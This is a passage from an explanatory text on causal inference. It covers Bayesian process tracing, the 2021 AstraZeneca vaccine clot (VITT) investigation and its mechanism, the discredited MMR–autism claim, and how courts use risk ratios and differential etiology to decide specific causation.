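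The list may still omit the true explanation, as van Fraassen warned. Bennett says this is why Bayesians never become 100 percent certain of an explanation.

### How far can we trust the numbers?

The most serious objection is that the probabilities are largely guesswork, and Fairfield and Charman mostly accept it. A physicist can often calculate the chance of a reading from a theory and a description of the instrument, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a former president would take credit for a reform. Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't help much, because the limits of the range are also guesses.

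In the Chilean case, if we trusted the politicians less and gave their statements 3 decibels instead of 10, the probability of Fairfield's explanation would drop from 95 to about 80 percent. Prior probabilities matter too. With the original weights, a reader who initially thought the supporters' interests were 20 times as likely an explanation as the president's challenge would end up undecided between them.

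Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several sets of priors, or publishing only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors. They think the method is most useful when experts disagree, because it shows whether the dispute is about the priors, the honesty of a source or the weight of a particular clue. If all the evidence points the same way, a good narrative works just as well and is much shorter. Their analysis of this one reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

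If the method works, different people who apply it to the same evidence should reach similar conclusions. Fairfield and Charman (2020), in *Reliability of Inference*, present this kind of reliability as the counterpart of replication in experimental research. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* (2025) checks whether the evidence in published case studies of climate politics justifies their conclusions. Such checks can expose weak arguments, but they don't measure how closely analysts would agree if they weighed the same clues separately. Fairfield and Charman report that a day or two of intensive training in the method is not enough, and that people's reasoning may get worse before it gets better.

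### Where do the probabilities come from?

A clue's weight depends on what would have happened in circumstances the investigator can't observe, so the case alone can't determine that weight. Mahoney describes process tracing as combining existing generalizations with observations from the case. Integrated Inferences goes further and says that a clue's value always depends on beliefs from outside the case. Its introduction accepts that the divide Goertz and Mahoney describe is culturally real, but denies that it is very deep.

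Humphreys and Jacobs's 2015 method lets researchers start with such beliefs but does not show how to justify them. *Process tracing* demonstrates how data from other cases could justify them. In one simulation of 1,000 cases, a background condition was present 90 percent of the time. Half of the cases responded to the suspected cause only if this condition was present, and in the other half the outcome depended on the condition alone. The analysis did not assume at the start that the condition was informative. After the program analyzed the data, it put the probability that the cause would make a difference in a new case at 45 percent. That probability rose only to 49 percent if the condition was present but fell to 4 percent if the condition was absent, which showed that the condition was a hoop clue.

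In a second simulation, only 10 percent of cases had the condition. Half of the cases needed both the condition and the suspected cause, and the other half needed only the cause. The probability started at 54 percent, rose to 90 percent if the condition was present and fell to 49 percent if it was absent, so the same kind of fact was now a smoking gun.

The other cases don't have to resemble the whole event. Geologists could interpret the fractured quartz without a large sample of mass extinctions because they had learned from craters and nuclear tests what breaks quartz in that way. Botanists learned about ferns from a volcanic eruption in 1980. For the Chilean reform, the most useful addition might be a record of how often politicians' accounts of their own successes match the documents.

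## What happened when case evidence and population data disagreed about vaccine clots?

In March 2021, European drug regulators had to decide whether the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine was causing blood clots. Their population data suggested that it wasn't, but doctors in several countries had seen a strange and often fatal combination of symptoms in recently vaccinated patients. Both sets of evidence were largely right because they were about different outcomes.

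### Fewer clots than expected

On March 7, Austria suspended one batch of the vaccine after reports of clots in people who had received it, and on March 11 Denmark paused its whole campaign. Such reports prove little by themselves, because clots are common and some people in any group of millions would have had one soon after vaccination anyway. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) therefore needed to know how many clots to expect in the same people without the vaccine.

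AstraZeneca had made this comparison for two common kinds of clot, and EMA's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) gives the results.

| Kind of clot | Reported | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Deep vein thrombosis, usually in a leg | 15 | 705 |
| Pulmonary embolism, in the lungs | 22 | 862 |

The EMA's safety committee called these figures reassuring but of limited value. If we took them literally, the vaccine would have prevented more than 97 percent of these clots. It is much more likely that most clots never reached the company's database, which relied almost entirely on people choosing to send in reports. If q is the share of clots that people report, then

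reported / expected = q × risk ratio

A result of 0.02 could mean that people reported 2 percent of clots and the vaccine had no effect, or that they reported 1 percent and the vaccine doubled the risk.

On March 18, the committee concluded that the vaccine did not increase the overall risk of clots. AFMPS's *Benefits of COVID-19 vaccine AstraZeneca still outweigh the risks* (2021), a notice from the Belgian medicines regulator, lists 469 reports of clots among about 20 million vaccinated people, fewer than expected. But it also lists 12 cases of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, a clot in the veins that drain the brain, among people under 50 within two weeks of vaccination. The committee had expected 1.35. It said that a causal link was possible but not proven.

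### What the patients had in common

Norway had sent out an alert on March 13 about three patients in their thirties and forties with these brain clots. Two days later, Germany's vaccine regulator described seven similar cases. According to the medical news site the limbic, the regulator would have expected one case after 1.6 million vaccinations.

Most of the patients also had very few platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. A shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding, so it is odd to find one together with clots. Rey's *A Case of Misdirected Immunity* explains how both can happen at once. The immune system activates platelets all over the body, and clotting uses them up faster than the body can replace them.

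A haematologist advising the EMA noticed that the cases resembled a known reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clots. In at most a few percent of patients, heparin provokes antibodies against platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that promotes clotting, and these patients develop clots and lose platelets. The comparison was imperfect because patients usually receive heparin over several days, which keeps the immune reaction going, whereas the vaccinated people had had a single injection. The haematologist wondered whether they had been exposed to the trigger before, perhaps by catching Covid-19.

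Blood tests soon supported the comparison. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* (2021) describes 11 patients in Germany and Austria, nine of them women, with a median age of 36. They fell ill 5 to 16 days after vaccination. Nine had clots in the veins of the brain, some had clots in the abdomen or lungs, and six of those with clots died. None had received heparin before the symptoms began. The researchers tested 28 blood samples that contained antibodies to PF4, and every sample activated platelets when PF4 was present. Blocking the receptor through which antibodies act on platelets stopped the activation.

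*Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (2021) describes five health workers, among about 130,000 vaccinated people, who fell ill 7 to 10 days after their first dose. All five had high levels of similar antibodies. *Pathologic antibodies to platelet factor 4 after CHADOX1 NCOV-19 vaccination* (Scully, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes another 23 patients, with symptoms 6 to 24 days after vaccination. Doctors later named the illness vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis, or VITT.

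The doctors had three kinds of evidence from Cartwright's catalogue: the right timing, an unusual kind of effect and an intermediate step. For the intermediate step, though, a positive antibody test was weak evidence of VITT. *High Prevalence of Anti-PF4 Antibodies Following ChAdOx1 nCov-19 (AZD1222) Vaccination* found antibodies to PF4 in 29 of 43 vaccinated people who had no clots. These antibodies were at low levels and did not activate platelets. Platelet activation distinguished the patients with VITT from these people.

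The UK government's *FOI 23 697 PDF attachment 4*, a record of its advisers' advice at the end of March, counts 30 cases of major clots with low platelets, or 1.7 per million doses. The advisers wrote that they still could not be sure the vaccine was responsible without evidence of a mechanism. In April, the EMA announced a possible link after reviewing 62 brain clots and 24 abdominal ones, of which 18 were fatal. The EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) says that about 25 million people had received the vaccine by then, and that its benefits still outweighed the risks.

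### How a real effect gets lost among ordinary clots

The EMA's figures show why the overall comparison could not have revealed VITT. By March 7, about 5.5 million people in the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. The EMA report gives their ages and the usual rates, at each age, of clotting disorders and of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis (a clot in the veins of the brain). From these we can calculate that, if the vaccine had no effect, about 665 of them would have had a clotting disorder in a two-week period, and three would have had cerebral venous sinus thrombosis.

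CIDRAP's *Researchers pinpoint cause of rare but life-threatening blood clots* puts the risk of VITT at roughly 1 in 200,000. At that rate, there would be about 28 cases among the 5.5 million. Of the 30 British cases, 22 were brain clots, so in the same proportion about 20 of the 28 would be brain clots.

| Outcome | Expected anyway | Extra cases from VITT | Total / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clots | 665 | 28 | 1.04 |
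| Clots in the veins of the brain | 3 | 20 | 7.7 |

A count that averages 665 typically varies by about 26 (its square root) through chance alone. Even if doctors had reported every clot and the EMA had known the usual rate exactly, 28 extra cases would have been hard to notice. Twenty extra brain clots would have been obvious, because so few were expected. Extra cases would stand out even more if we could count only brain clots with low platelets, since hardly any of those would be expected.

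If 1.35 cases are expected, the chance of seeing 12 or more is about 1 in 45 million. That figure overstates the evidence against chance, because the EMA was unsure of the usual rate and doctors may have looked harder for clots in vaccinated people. Even if the usual rate were twice as high, the chance would be only about 1 in 38,000. Searching many places for a cluster, as with the cancer map, could not easily explain so many cases.

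Suppose the vaccine multiplies the rate of one rare kind of clot by r and has no effect on the others. If that kind normally makes up a share s of all clots, then

risk ratio for all clots = 1 + s × (r − 1)

Whiteley, Ip and colleagues (2022), in *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 with major venous, arterial*, studied the health records of 46 million adults in England. Among people under 70, the adjusted rate of clots in the veins of the brain was 2.27 times as high in the four weeks after an AstraZeneca dose as in unvaccinated people. For all clots in veins, the ratio was 0.97, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.05.

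These results are consistent. Before vaccination, brain clots were 207 of the 14,769 clots in veins, or 1.4 percent. Multiplying their rate by 2.27 would raise the overall rate of clots in veins by less than 2 percent (1.4 percent × 1.27), which is well within the margin of error.

### Was there "no evidence for causation"?

Dawid and Musio mentioned the vaccine clot scare in a footnote to their paper on causes of effects, posted on March 31, 2021. They used it to show that a causal question depends on how we define the outcome. But they added that even for the rare brain clots, "there was no evidence for causation".

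That was too strong, because the EMA had published the comparison of 12 cases with the 1.35 expected almost two weeks earlier. If we treat those numbers as an unconfounded risk ratio, the formula that Dawid and Musio themselves use gives a probability of causation of at least 0.89 for a vaccinated person under 50 with such a clot. It would have been fair to say that there was no proof, since one could reasonably have distrusted the inputs and the antibody studies had not yet appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

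The overall figures could not have settled any patient's case either, since an average effect of zero leaves the probability of causation open.

### From a cold virus to a clot

The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines use an adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into cells. For almost five years after the first cases, nobody knew which ingredient triggered VITT. In February 2026, Jing Jing Wang, Andreas Greinacher and their colleagues reported that it was protein VII, which is found in the core of the adenovirus.

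*Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT* (2026) reports the amino acid sequences of the PF4 antibodies from 21 patients and the sequence of part of an antibody gene from 100 patients. The antibodies' light chains, the smaller of the two kinds of protein chain in an antibody, came from one of two versions of a gene, IGLV3-21\*02 or IGLV3-21\*03. The antibodies also shared a mutation, K31E, which replaces a positively charged amino acid with a negatively charged one at position 31.

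To find the trigger, the researchers separated out antibodies that attached to different parts of the adenovirus. Only those that attached to protein VII included any that matched the patients' PF4 antibodies. Antibodies to the intact virus or to its other proteins did not. The sequence of events appears to be as follows:

1. The immune system makes antibodies against protein VII.
2. In someone with one of the two gene versions, some of these antibodies recognize a particular stretch of the protein.
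3. As the cells that make them multiply, their antibody genes mutate, and in very rare cases the K31E mutation appears.
4. The altered antibody attaches to PF4, which is strongly positively charged, as that stretch of protein VII is.
5. The antibodies gather PF4 into clusters, which activate platelets and cause clots.

The researchers tested the third and fourth steps by reversing the mutation in an antibody that caused clotting, restoring the original amino acid at position 31. The altered antibody no longer promoted clotting in laboratory tests or in living animals, and it now attached mainly to protein VII. This is a direct but-for test of the mutation because it changes only that part of the antibody.

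Rey adds that healthy vaccinated people also had antibodies to protein VII, but theirs did not attach to PF4. This helps explain why VITT is so rare. The vaccine causes it only in combination with other conditions, including a particular version of a gene and a chance mutation, just as the short circuit starts a fire only if there is something nearby to burn. Because the mutation arises after birth in a few immune cells, a genetic test before vaccination could have identified the people at risk but could not have predicted which of them would fall ill.

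### The same illness without a vaccine

Flinders University's *Scientific sleuthing solves vaccine side-effect* recounts two earlier discoveries that pointed towards the adenovirus. In 2023, Theodore Warkentin described a virtually identical illness in people who had caught an adenovirus naturally, some of whom died. A year later, he and researchers from Flinders and Greifswald found that these patients' antibodies were indistinguishable from those of vaccinated patients. The infected patients had not received the vaccine's other ingredients, so the adenovirus was the likely source.

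The 2023 finding that adenovirus infection could also explain these antibodies strengthened the general claim about the vaccine but weakened one clue in individual cases. Until then, a doctor who found the antibodies in a vaccinated patient knew of no other cause except heparin or a rare spontaneous form of the heparin reaction. Now, if a patient had a cold and a vaccination in the same month, the antibodies would not show which was responsible, and the doctor would need to look at the timing and test for a recent infection. Symptoms that began nine days after vaccination, with no sign of infection, would still point strongly to the vaccine.

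The infections may also explain how one injection could be enough, which had puzzled the haematologist. According to CIDRAP, the researchers think that patients with VITT had probably caught an adenovirus before their vaccination, which prepared their immune cells to recognize protein VII. If so, and if a patient would have stayed well had either the infection or the vaccination not happened, both pass the but-for test.

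### What a study that finds nothing can rule out

If an illness strikes a share p of vaccinated people, the chance of seeing no cases among n of them is about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5 percent when np is 3. Researchers would therefore have to vaccinate 600,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of VITT at a risk of 1 in 200,000.

No vaccine trial was nearly that large. *Thromboembolic and hemorrhagic risks after vaccination against SARS-CoV-2* pools eight randomized trials with nearly 200,000 participants. It found no overall increase in clots and no reported cases of low platelets. Suppose, for simplicity, that 100,000 participants received an adenovirus vaccine. Finding no cases of VITT among them would rule out a risk much above 1 in 33,000, but at the true risk, a trial of that size would have a 61 percent chance of finding none.

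Even a whole country can have too few cases to show whether a vaccine causes a rare clot. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* covered 2.53 million vaccinated people in Scotland, where two vaccines were in use. It reported just six brain clots of this kind after vaccination and concluded only that any effect must be extremely rare.

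The English study of 46 million adults ruled out a large increase in ordinary clots from the vaccine in people under 70, unless some hidden difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people concealed it. Unvaccinated adults had about 140 clots in veins per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 107 per million in four weeks. The top of the confidence interval was an increase of 5 percent, or about five extra clots per million. But a VITT risk of 1 in 200,000 is also five per million, so the result was compatible with the vaccine having caused every case of VITT.

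Research in Denmark and Norway was less reassuring about clots in general. *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia and bleeding* compared vaccinated people aged 18 to 65 with the general population in earlier years. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's summary, clots in veins were 1.97 times as common as expected among vaccinated people, and clots in the veins of the brain were 20.25 times as common. There were 11 extra clots in veins per 100,000 vaccinations, about 20 times the usual estimate for VITT.

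Some of that difference may come from closer attention to vaccinated people. Whiteley and colleagues stopped counting on March 18, 2021, when the EMA's committee discussed the reports, because they expected doctors to look harder for clots afterward. The Danish and Norwegian researchers followed people for 28 days after vaccinations that continued until March 11, so they were still counting after the alarm. However, *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* also found more clots in veins after the AstraZeneca vaccine, using a self-controlled design, which compares each person's risk shortly after vaccination with their risk at other times. The evidence for VITT is much stronger than the evidence about ordinary clots, on which good studies still disagree.

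### When the case reports were wrong

Striking cases can also mislead. In a 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight of them had linked the first symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Many British parents then refused the vaccine.

As with VITT, the cases seemed to follow vaccination closely. But children have their first MMR dose early in their second year, which is also when many parents begin to notice signs of autism. Suppose that 600,000 children a year have the vaccine, that 1 percent of them are autistic, and that their parents first notice signs at times spread evenly over the next two years. Even if the vaccine has no effect, about 115 families a year will notice the first signs within two weeks of the injection. Finding eight such families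 is therefore not surprising, but finding 12 brain clots was, because only one or two were likely.

Population studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Anders Hviid and colleagues conducted the largest, following 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. They reported in 2019 that the autism rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children (95 percent confidence interval, 0.85 to 1.02). They also found no increase among children with a family history of autism and no cluster of diagnoses after vaccination. *The Lancet* had retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, and the journalist Brian Deer showed that it misreported the children's medical histories. Even an honest report of 12 such children would have been weak evidence that the vaccine causes autism.

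The Danish result can't exclude an effect on one child in 100,000, for the same reason that the overall clot figures couldn't exclude VITT. A 2 percent increase in a condition that affects 1 percent of children would be one extra case per 5,000 children. But the result does refute the claim that MMR was a major cause of autism, which is what frightened parents. To defend a much rarer effect, someone would need to find a distinctive form of autism that hardly ever occurs in unvaccinated children, or a biological trace like the PF4 antibodies, and nobody has found either.

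## How do courts get from group studies to one claimant?

Drug regulators could act once they believed that the vaccine was causing some of the clots. A court deciding whether to compensate one patient must also decide whether the vaccine caused that patient's clot. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bulone v. Monsanto Company* (2025), a claimant must show that the chemicals "could have caused" the injury (general causation) and that the exposure "did in fact result in" it (specific causation). The claimant must prove both by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely than not.

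Science helps much more with the first question than with the second. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues point out in *Differential Etiology* (2021) that most scientists have never heard the term "specific causation", and that courts usually have to answer both questions from the same group studies.

### Three thousand women and a cholesterol drug

More than 3,000 women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. A federal court in South Carolina handled the cases together, and the two sides picked four as test cases.

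The women had trouble proving general causation because the judge wanted evidence for each dose of Lipitor, which comes in tablets of 10, 20, 40 and 80 milligrams. People who breathe in asbestos seldom know how much they inhaled, but these women knew their exact doses, and trials had tested the same ones. Their expert could show a statistically significant link with diabetes at 80 milligrams but not at 10. He had inferred the effects of 20 and 40 milligrams from those of 10 and 80, so when the judge excluded his opinion on 10 milligrams, the judge also excluded his opinions on 20 and 40.

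The judge also excluded much of a statistician's evidence. The statistician's first test of some early trial data gave a p-value of 0.0654, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. He left that result out of his report and instead gave a p-value of 0.04 from a different test. The judge accepted that the second test could be valid but objected to his choice of which result to report.

The test case of Juanita Hempstead shows the difficulty with specific causation. Her expert put Lipitor's risk ratio for diabetes at 1.6, but admitted that studies had found higher ratios for Hempstead's other risk factors: 1.76 for her high blood pressure, more than 5 for her body mass index and 12 for her adult weight gain. The expert replied that studies still found an added risk from Lipitor after allowing for age and weight. That was a good argument that Lipitor can cause diabetes in people like Hempstead, but it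 did not show that Lipitor had caused hers. The expert also said she would count Lipitor as a contributing factor whenever a patient developed diabetes while taking it, which would make a finding of specific causation automatic for every such patient.

According to *In re Lipitor*, the experts on specific causation in the test cases had relied on "nothing more than an increased risk and temporal association". The women who took 80 milligrams could still have won, because in one trial, patients with certain characteristics who took that dose had a risk ratio above two. The judge asked all the remaining claimants for any evidence that could support their cases. One group showed only that they had developed diabetes after taking Lipitor and lacked certain other risk factors. Another sent boxes of records, including colonoscopy pictures. The judge ruled against all of them, and an appeals court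 agreed in 2018.

Lipitor may still have harmed some of the women. If the ratio of 1.6 applied to all 3,000 of them, and the drug never prevents diabetes, it caused more than 1,100 of their cases (37.5 percent). The evidence was anonymous, in Cartwright's terms, because it did not identify which cases these were, but the law required each woman to show that Lipitor had caused her own diabetes.

### Why courts look for a doubled risk

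Many later rulings took the number two from a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that some parents blamed for their children's birth defects. In 1993, the Supreme Court used the case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, to tell federal judges to check that an expert's methods are reliable. It then sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Alex Kozinski of that court ruled in 1995 that the families had to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

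Kozinski started from the fact that about one baby in 1,000 has a limb defect of the kind at issue. If the rate among babies exposed to Bendectin were three in 1,000, the drug would have caused two of every three cases among them, and any one family could say that it probably caused their child's defect. If the rate were 1.5 in 1,000, the drug would have caused only one case in three. The best estimates of Bendectin's risk ratio, the rate among exposed babies divided by the rate among unexposed babies, were around 1.1.

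American courts have since used the number in different ways.

| Is a risk ratio above two required? | Examples |
|---|---|
| Yes | The Texas Supreme Court in a 2011 case about the painkiller Vioxx; federal trial courts in California and Oregon in 1996 |
| No, a slightly lower ratio may do | The Ninth Circuit in a 2002 case about radiation from the Hanford nuclear site |
| No, other evidence can make up for a lower ratio | The New Jersey Supreme Court in a 1992 asbestos case; a California appeals court in a 2019 case about talcum powder |

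Only a few courts strictly require a ratio above two. Many more accept that such a ratio can show that an exposure probably caused a claimant's illness. Sanders and colleagues agree in principle, if the studies are sound and apply to the claimant. They would be wary of a ratio from a single study, or one whose margin of error extended well below two. The claimant's dose also matters. The man in the Vioxx case had taken 25 milligrams a day for only 25 days, so a ratio found among people who took more of the drug, or took it for longer, could overstate his risk.

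### What a ratio below two leaves open

Kozinski also argued that a ratio below two suggests the drug probably did not cause the injury. This is a mistake, because the ratio gives only a lower limit on the probability of causation. For Lipitor, a ratio of 1.6 puts that probability between 0.375 and 1, assuming the studies are free of confounding and diabetes is uncommon among the women in them.

Sanders and colleagues repeat an example from Dawid that shows how far the truth can be above the lower limit. Half the population has variant G of a gene, and the other half has variant N.

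| | Recover with aspirin | Recover without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Variant G | 0% | 24% |
| Variant N | 60% | 0% |
| Everyone | 30% | 12% |

The bottom row is the same as in Ann's trial, where the probability that aspirin cured her was at least 0.6. But nobody with variant G recovers after taking aspirin. Ann did recover, so she must have variant N, and without the aspirin she would still have had her headache. The probability that aspirin cured her is therefore 1, and we can work this out without testing her genes.

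Suppose that 40 percent of people with variant G recover without aspirin, instead of 24 percent. The overall recovery rate without aspirin rises to 20 percent, and the risk ratio falls to 1.5. Kozinski's reasoning would then imply that aspirin probably didn't cure Ann, even though we can still be certain that it did.

Few real exposures divide people so neatly. A claimant with a ratio of 1.5 and no other evidence should lose for failing to prove the case, but the ratio does not justify a court in finding that the exposure was harmless to that person or in refusing to look at further evidence. The claimant may have had a higher dose than the people in the studies, or belong to a more sensitive group.

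A claimant may also have become ill sooner than they otherwise would have. Hempstead's expert made this argument about Lipitor, and Greenland and Robins showed that the risk ratio can badly understate the harm in this situation.

### Ruling causes in, then out

Experts who testify about specific causation usually say they have done a differential etiology, which means finding the cause of an illness by elimination. Many courts call it "differential diagnosis", the doctor's term for identifying which disease a patient has. This confusion makes the method sound better tested than it is. A doctor who gets a diagnosis wrong will often find out because the treatment fails, as a federal judge in Georgia pointed out in a 2007 case, but an expert who blames the wrong chemical in court isn't corrected in this way.

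Judges commonly describe three steps:

1. Establish which illness the claimant has.
2. Rule in the causes that are able to produce that illness, including the one in the lawsuit at the dose the claimant received.
3. Rule out the alternatives until one cause remains or is clearly the most likely.

The first step can decide a case by itself. A girl's family blamed her birth defects on Benlate, a fungicide her mother had been exposed to while pregnant. Their experts ruled out a genetic cause because the girl had too few signs of CHARGE syndrome, a rare genetic condition. Then a test found a mutation in her CHD7 gene, and everyone previously known to have that mutation had the syndrome. One expert still blamed Benlate, suggesting that it had somehow acted together with the mutation, and the court excluded his testimony.

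The second step is general causation again. Sanders and colleagues recommend judging it with the considerations the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed in 1965, such as the strength of the association, its consistency across studies and whether larger doses do more harm. They think several of these also help judge causation in an individual case. Timing is one, since nobody develops mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, within a year of first breathing in asbestos.

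The third step is the hardest, and courts have said least about it. In more than 70 rulings, courts have repeated that experts should use "standard diagnostic techniques" to rule out alternative causes, but they haven't explained how. The step is easy when there are hardly any alternatives. If someone's leg was sound before a car crash and broken right after it, no epidemiologist is needed to identify the cause. Nearly everyone with mesothelioma has been in contact with asbestos, so lawyers call it a signature disease, but most illnesses aren't so closely tied to one cause.

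The Ninth Circuit examined this step strictly in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, decided in August 2025. Peter Engilis blamed his blood cancer on the weedkiller Roundup, and his expert, Andrew Schneider, offered a differential etiology. The court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude it because Schneider had not reliably ruled out obesity as a possible cause. Product Law Perspective (2025) reports that Schneider had never examined Engilis and could not say whether he was obese. Schneider relied on his clinical experience to maintain that obesity does not contribute to this cancer, although some published research has found an association. Engilis had no other expert on causation, so he lost without a trial.

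The appeals judges also said there is no presumption in favor of admitting expert testimony. In 2019, the trial court handling the Roundup cases had been more lenient, writing that medicine "partakes of art as well as science" and that judges should usually admit opinions on specific causation that lean towards art.

### Must the other risk factors be rivals?

Ruling out obesity makes sense if either obesity or the weedkiller caused the cancer, but not both. Often, though, a person would have stayed well if either factor had been missing. Sanders and colleagues use invented figures from the epidemiologist Noel Weiss for yearly cases of womb-lining cancer per 100,000 women.

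| | No estrogen | Estrogen for over five years | Risk ratio for estrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not obese | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| Obese | 150 | 300 | 2 |

Of the 200 cases among women who take estrogen and are not obese, only 50 would be expected without the drug, so the probability of causation is at least 0.75. For obese women who take estrogen, the probability is at least 150/300, or 0.5, which is just short of what a claimant needs. Obesity weakens the claim here because each factor adds the same number of cases whether or not the other is present.

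If the two risks multiplied instead, there would be 600 cases among obese women on estrogen. Estrogen would then quadruple the risk whatever a woman weighed, and the probability that it was a cause of an estrogen user's cancer would be at least 0.75. By the same method, the probability that obesity was a cause of an obese user's cancer would be at least 0.67. The two figures add up to more than 1, as they did for smoking and asbestos.

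The but-for test therefore depends on how much the exposure raises the risk among people who share the claimant's other risk factors. How dangerous those other factors are does not settle it. Sanders and colleagues describe a claimant exposed to cause X, with a ratio of 2.1, and cause Y, with a ratio of 20, and say that Y looks like the more probable cause. But if the risks multiply, people with both exposures have 42 times the usual risk, and at least 52 percent of their cases would not have happened without X. If the risks add, people with both have 21.1 times the usual risk, and the minimum for X drops to about 5 percent. An expert needs data on people with both exposures to know which is closer to the truth, and such data are often scarce.

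Courts seem to have taken the same view of asbestos. For lung cancer, typical risk ratios are about 5 for asbestos and 10 for smoking, yet Sanders and colleagues know of no court that has excluded an expert's testimony about asbestos because the claimant's smoking was the stronger cause. They suggest that this might be justified by the special rule that lets a homeowner sue either of two people whose fires merged and burned down the house. Courts may not need a special rule, because the two risks come fairly close to multiplying. Heavy exposure to asbestos may therefore more than double the risk of lung cancer even among smokers.

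On this reasoning, the South Carolina court overemphasized the difference between Lipitor's ratio of 1.6 and the much higher ratios for Hempstead's weight. The main weakness of her claim was that Lipitor's ratio was only 1.6 and she lacked evidence that it was higher in women like her.

### When most cases have no known cause

Elimination is also difficult when doctors can't explain most cases of a disease. Brian Milward had a rare form of acute myeloid leukemia and blamed benzene. An appeals court accepted his evidence that benzene can cause it, but in 2013 the trial court excluded his expert on specific causation. Between 70 and 80 percent of acute myeloid leukemia cases have no known cause. The judge said that even if the expert could rule out smoking and obesity, there would still be a high probability that nobody could identify the cause.

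Sanders and colleagues give an example in which 40 percent of cases have no known cause, 35 percent come from cause A and 25 percent from cause B. If an expert rules out B, the chance that A was responsible rises from 35 percent to 35/75, or 47 percent, which is still too low to show that A was more likely than not the cause. An expert who forgets about the unexplained cases will conclude that it must have been A. Sanders and colleagues think that courts may reasonably ignore unknown causes that account for a small share of cases, but that how small the share must be is partly a question of policy.

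However, a claim can succeed even when a large share of cases is unexplained. Suppose 10,000 of a million people work with some chemical, and the disease affects one in 10,000 people without exposure and five in 10,000 with it. The unexposed will have 99 cases and the workers five, four of them due to the chemical. So 100 of the 104 cases, or 96 percent, have no known cause, but there is an 80 percent chance that the chemical caused a sick worker's disease. Unknown causes affect both groups, so comparing the groups already allows for them.

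Milward and the claimants in several similar lawsuits had no studies showing that exposure like theirs at least doubled the risk. That was a better reason to reject their claims than the number of unexplained cases of their diseases.

Claimants can also look for evidence in the illness itself. In 2008, a federal court in Pennsylvania considered the case of a child who developed lymphoma after using Elidel, an eczema cream that acts on the immune system. Most such lymphomas have no known cause. The judge suggested comparing the child's cancer with the lymphomas that transplant patients sometimes develop after taking related drugs. Those usually start in B cells, a type of white blood cell. They appear 4.2 years after the transplant on average, and never sooner than 1.7 years. The child's cancer started in T cells, another type, and doctors found it less than seven months after the child first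 used the cream. The cell type and timing therefore counted against the claim, though a B-cell cancer four years after first use would have helped it considerably.

### The manual on judges' desks

Many American judges turn to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for help with such questions. The manual is published by the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies, and its fourth edition came out on December 31, 2025. It is not binding, but the law firm Dechert expects courts to consult it on rulings that can end a case.

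The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) divides the work among three fields. Exposure scientists estimate how much of a substance got into the body. Toxicologists study what a given dose does, mostly in animals and cells, and epidemiologists compare groups of people. All three help show what a substance can do, but only the dose estimate is specific to the claimant.

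The epidemiology chapter has a new section on genetics that deals more directly with specific causation. Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* quotes the section's advice that, when a claimant has a gene variant linked to the disease, the court should ask whether the variant can cause the disease at all, whether it does so without the exposure, and whether it is a rival explanation for this claimant's illness. The second question matters for the estrogen figures, since a gene that makes people more sensitive to a chemical strengthens a claim against the chemical's manufacturer. The chapter treats entirely genetic diseases, such as sickle cell anemia, as extreme examples.

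The blog, which takes the side of companies facing such lawsuits, objects that this leaves out a third possibility. A gene may make people more vulnerable to the DNA damage that normal processes in the body constantly cause, so that they develop cancer without a chemical contributing. The objection is fair, and it gives both sides a reason to test for such genes. In August 2025, an Illinois jury rejected a claim that the heartburn drug Zantac had caused a man's colorectal cancer. According to the blog, he had not taken a test for a relevant mutation.

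### Is a number enough?

A claimant who wins solely on a risk ratio of 2.1 has won on statistics about other people. Many philosophers and lawyers think such statistics alone should never be enough, however high the ratio.

In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. There were no tickets. If the organizers sue one spectator at random, the probability that he did not pay is 50.1 percent. But it seems wrong to make him pay on that basis, and the organizers could use the same argument to win against all 1,000, including the 499 who had paid.

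The best-known example is based on a real case. A woman in Massachusetts said that a bus had forced her off the road at night, and she sued the only company licensed to run buses on that street. In 1945 the state's highest court ruled that the license was not enough to show that the bus belonged to the company. In Laurence Tribe's later version, a blue bus runs someone over, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that one company owns four-fifths of the blue buses in town.

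Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence should have the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. In a dispute over which company's bus caused an accident, a witness who read a company's name on the bus reports that name because it was there. The company's share of the town's buses has no such connection to the accident.

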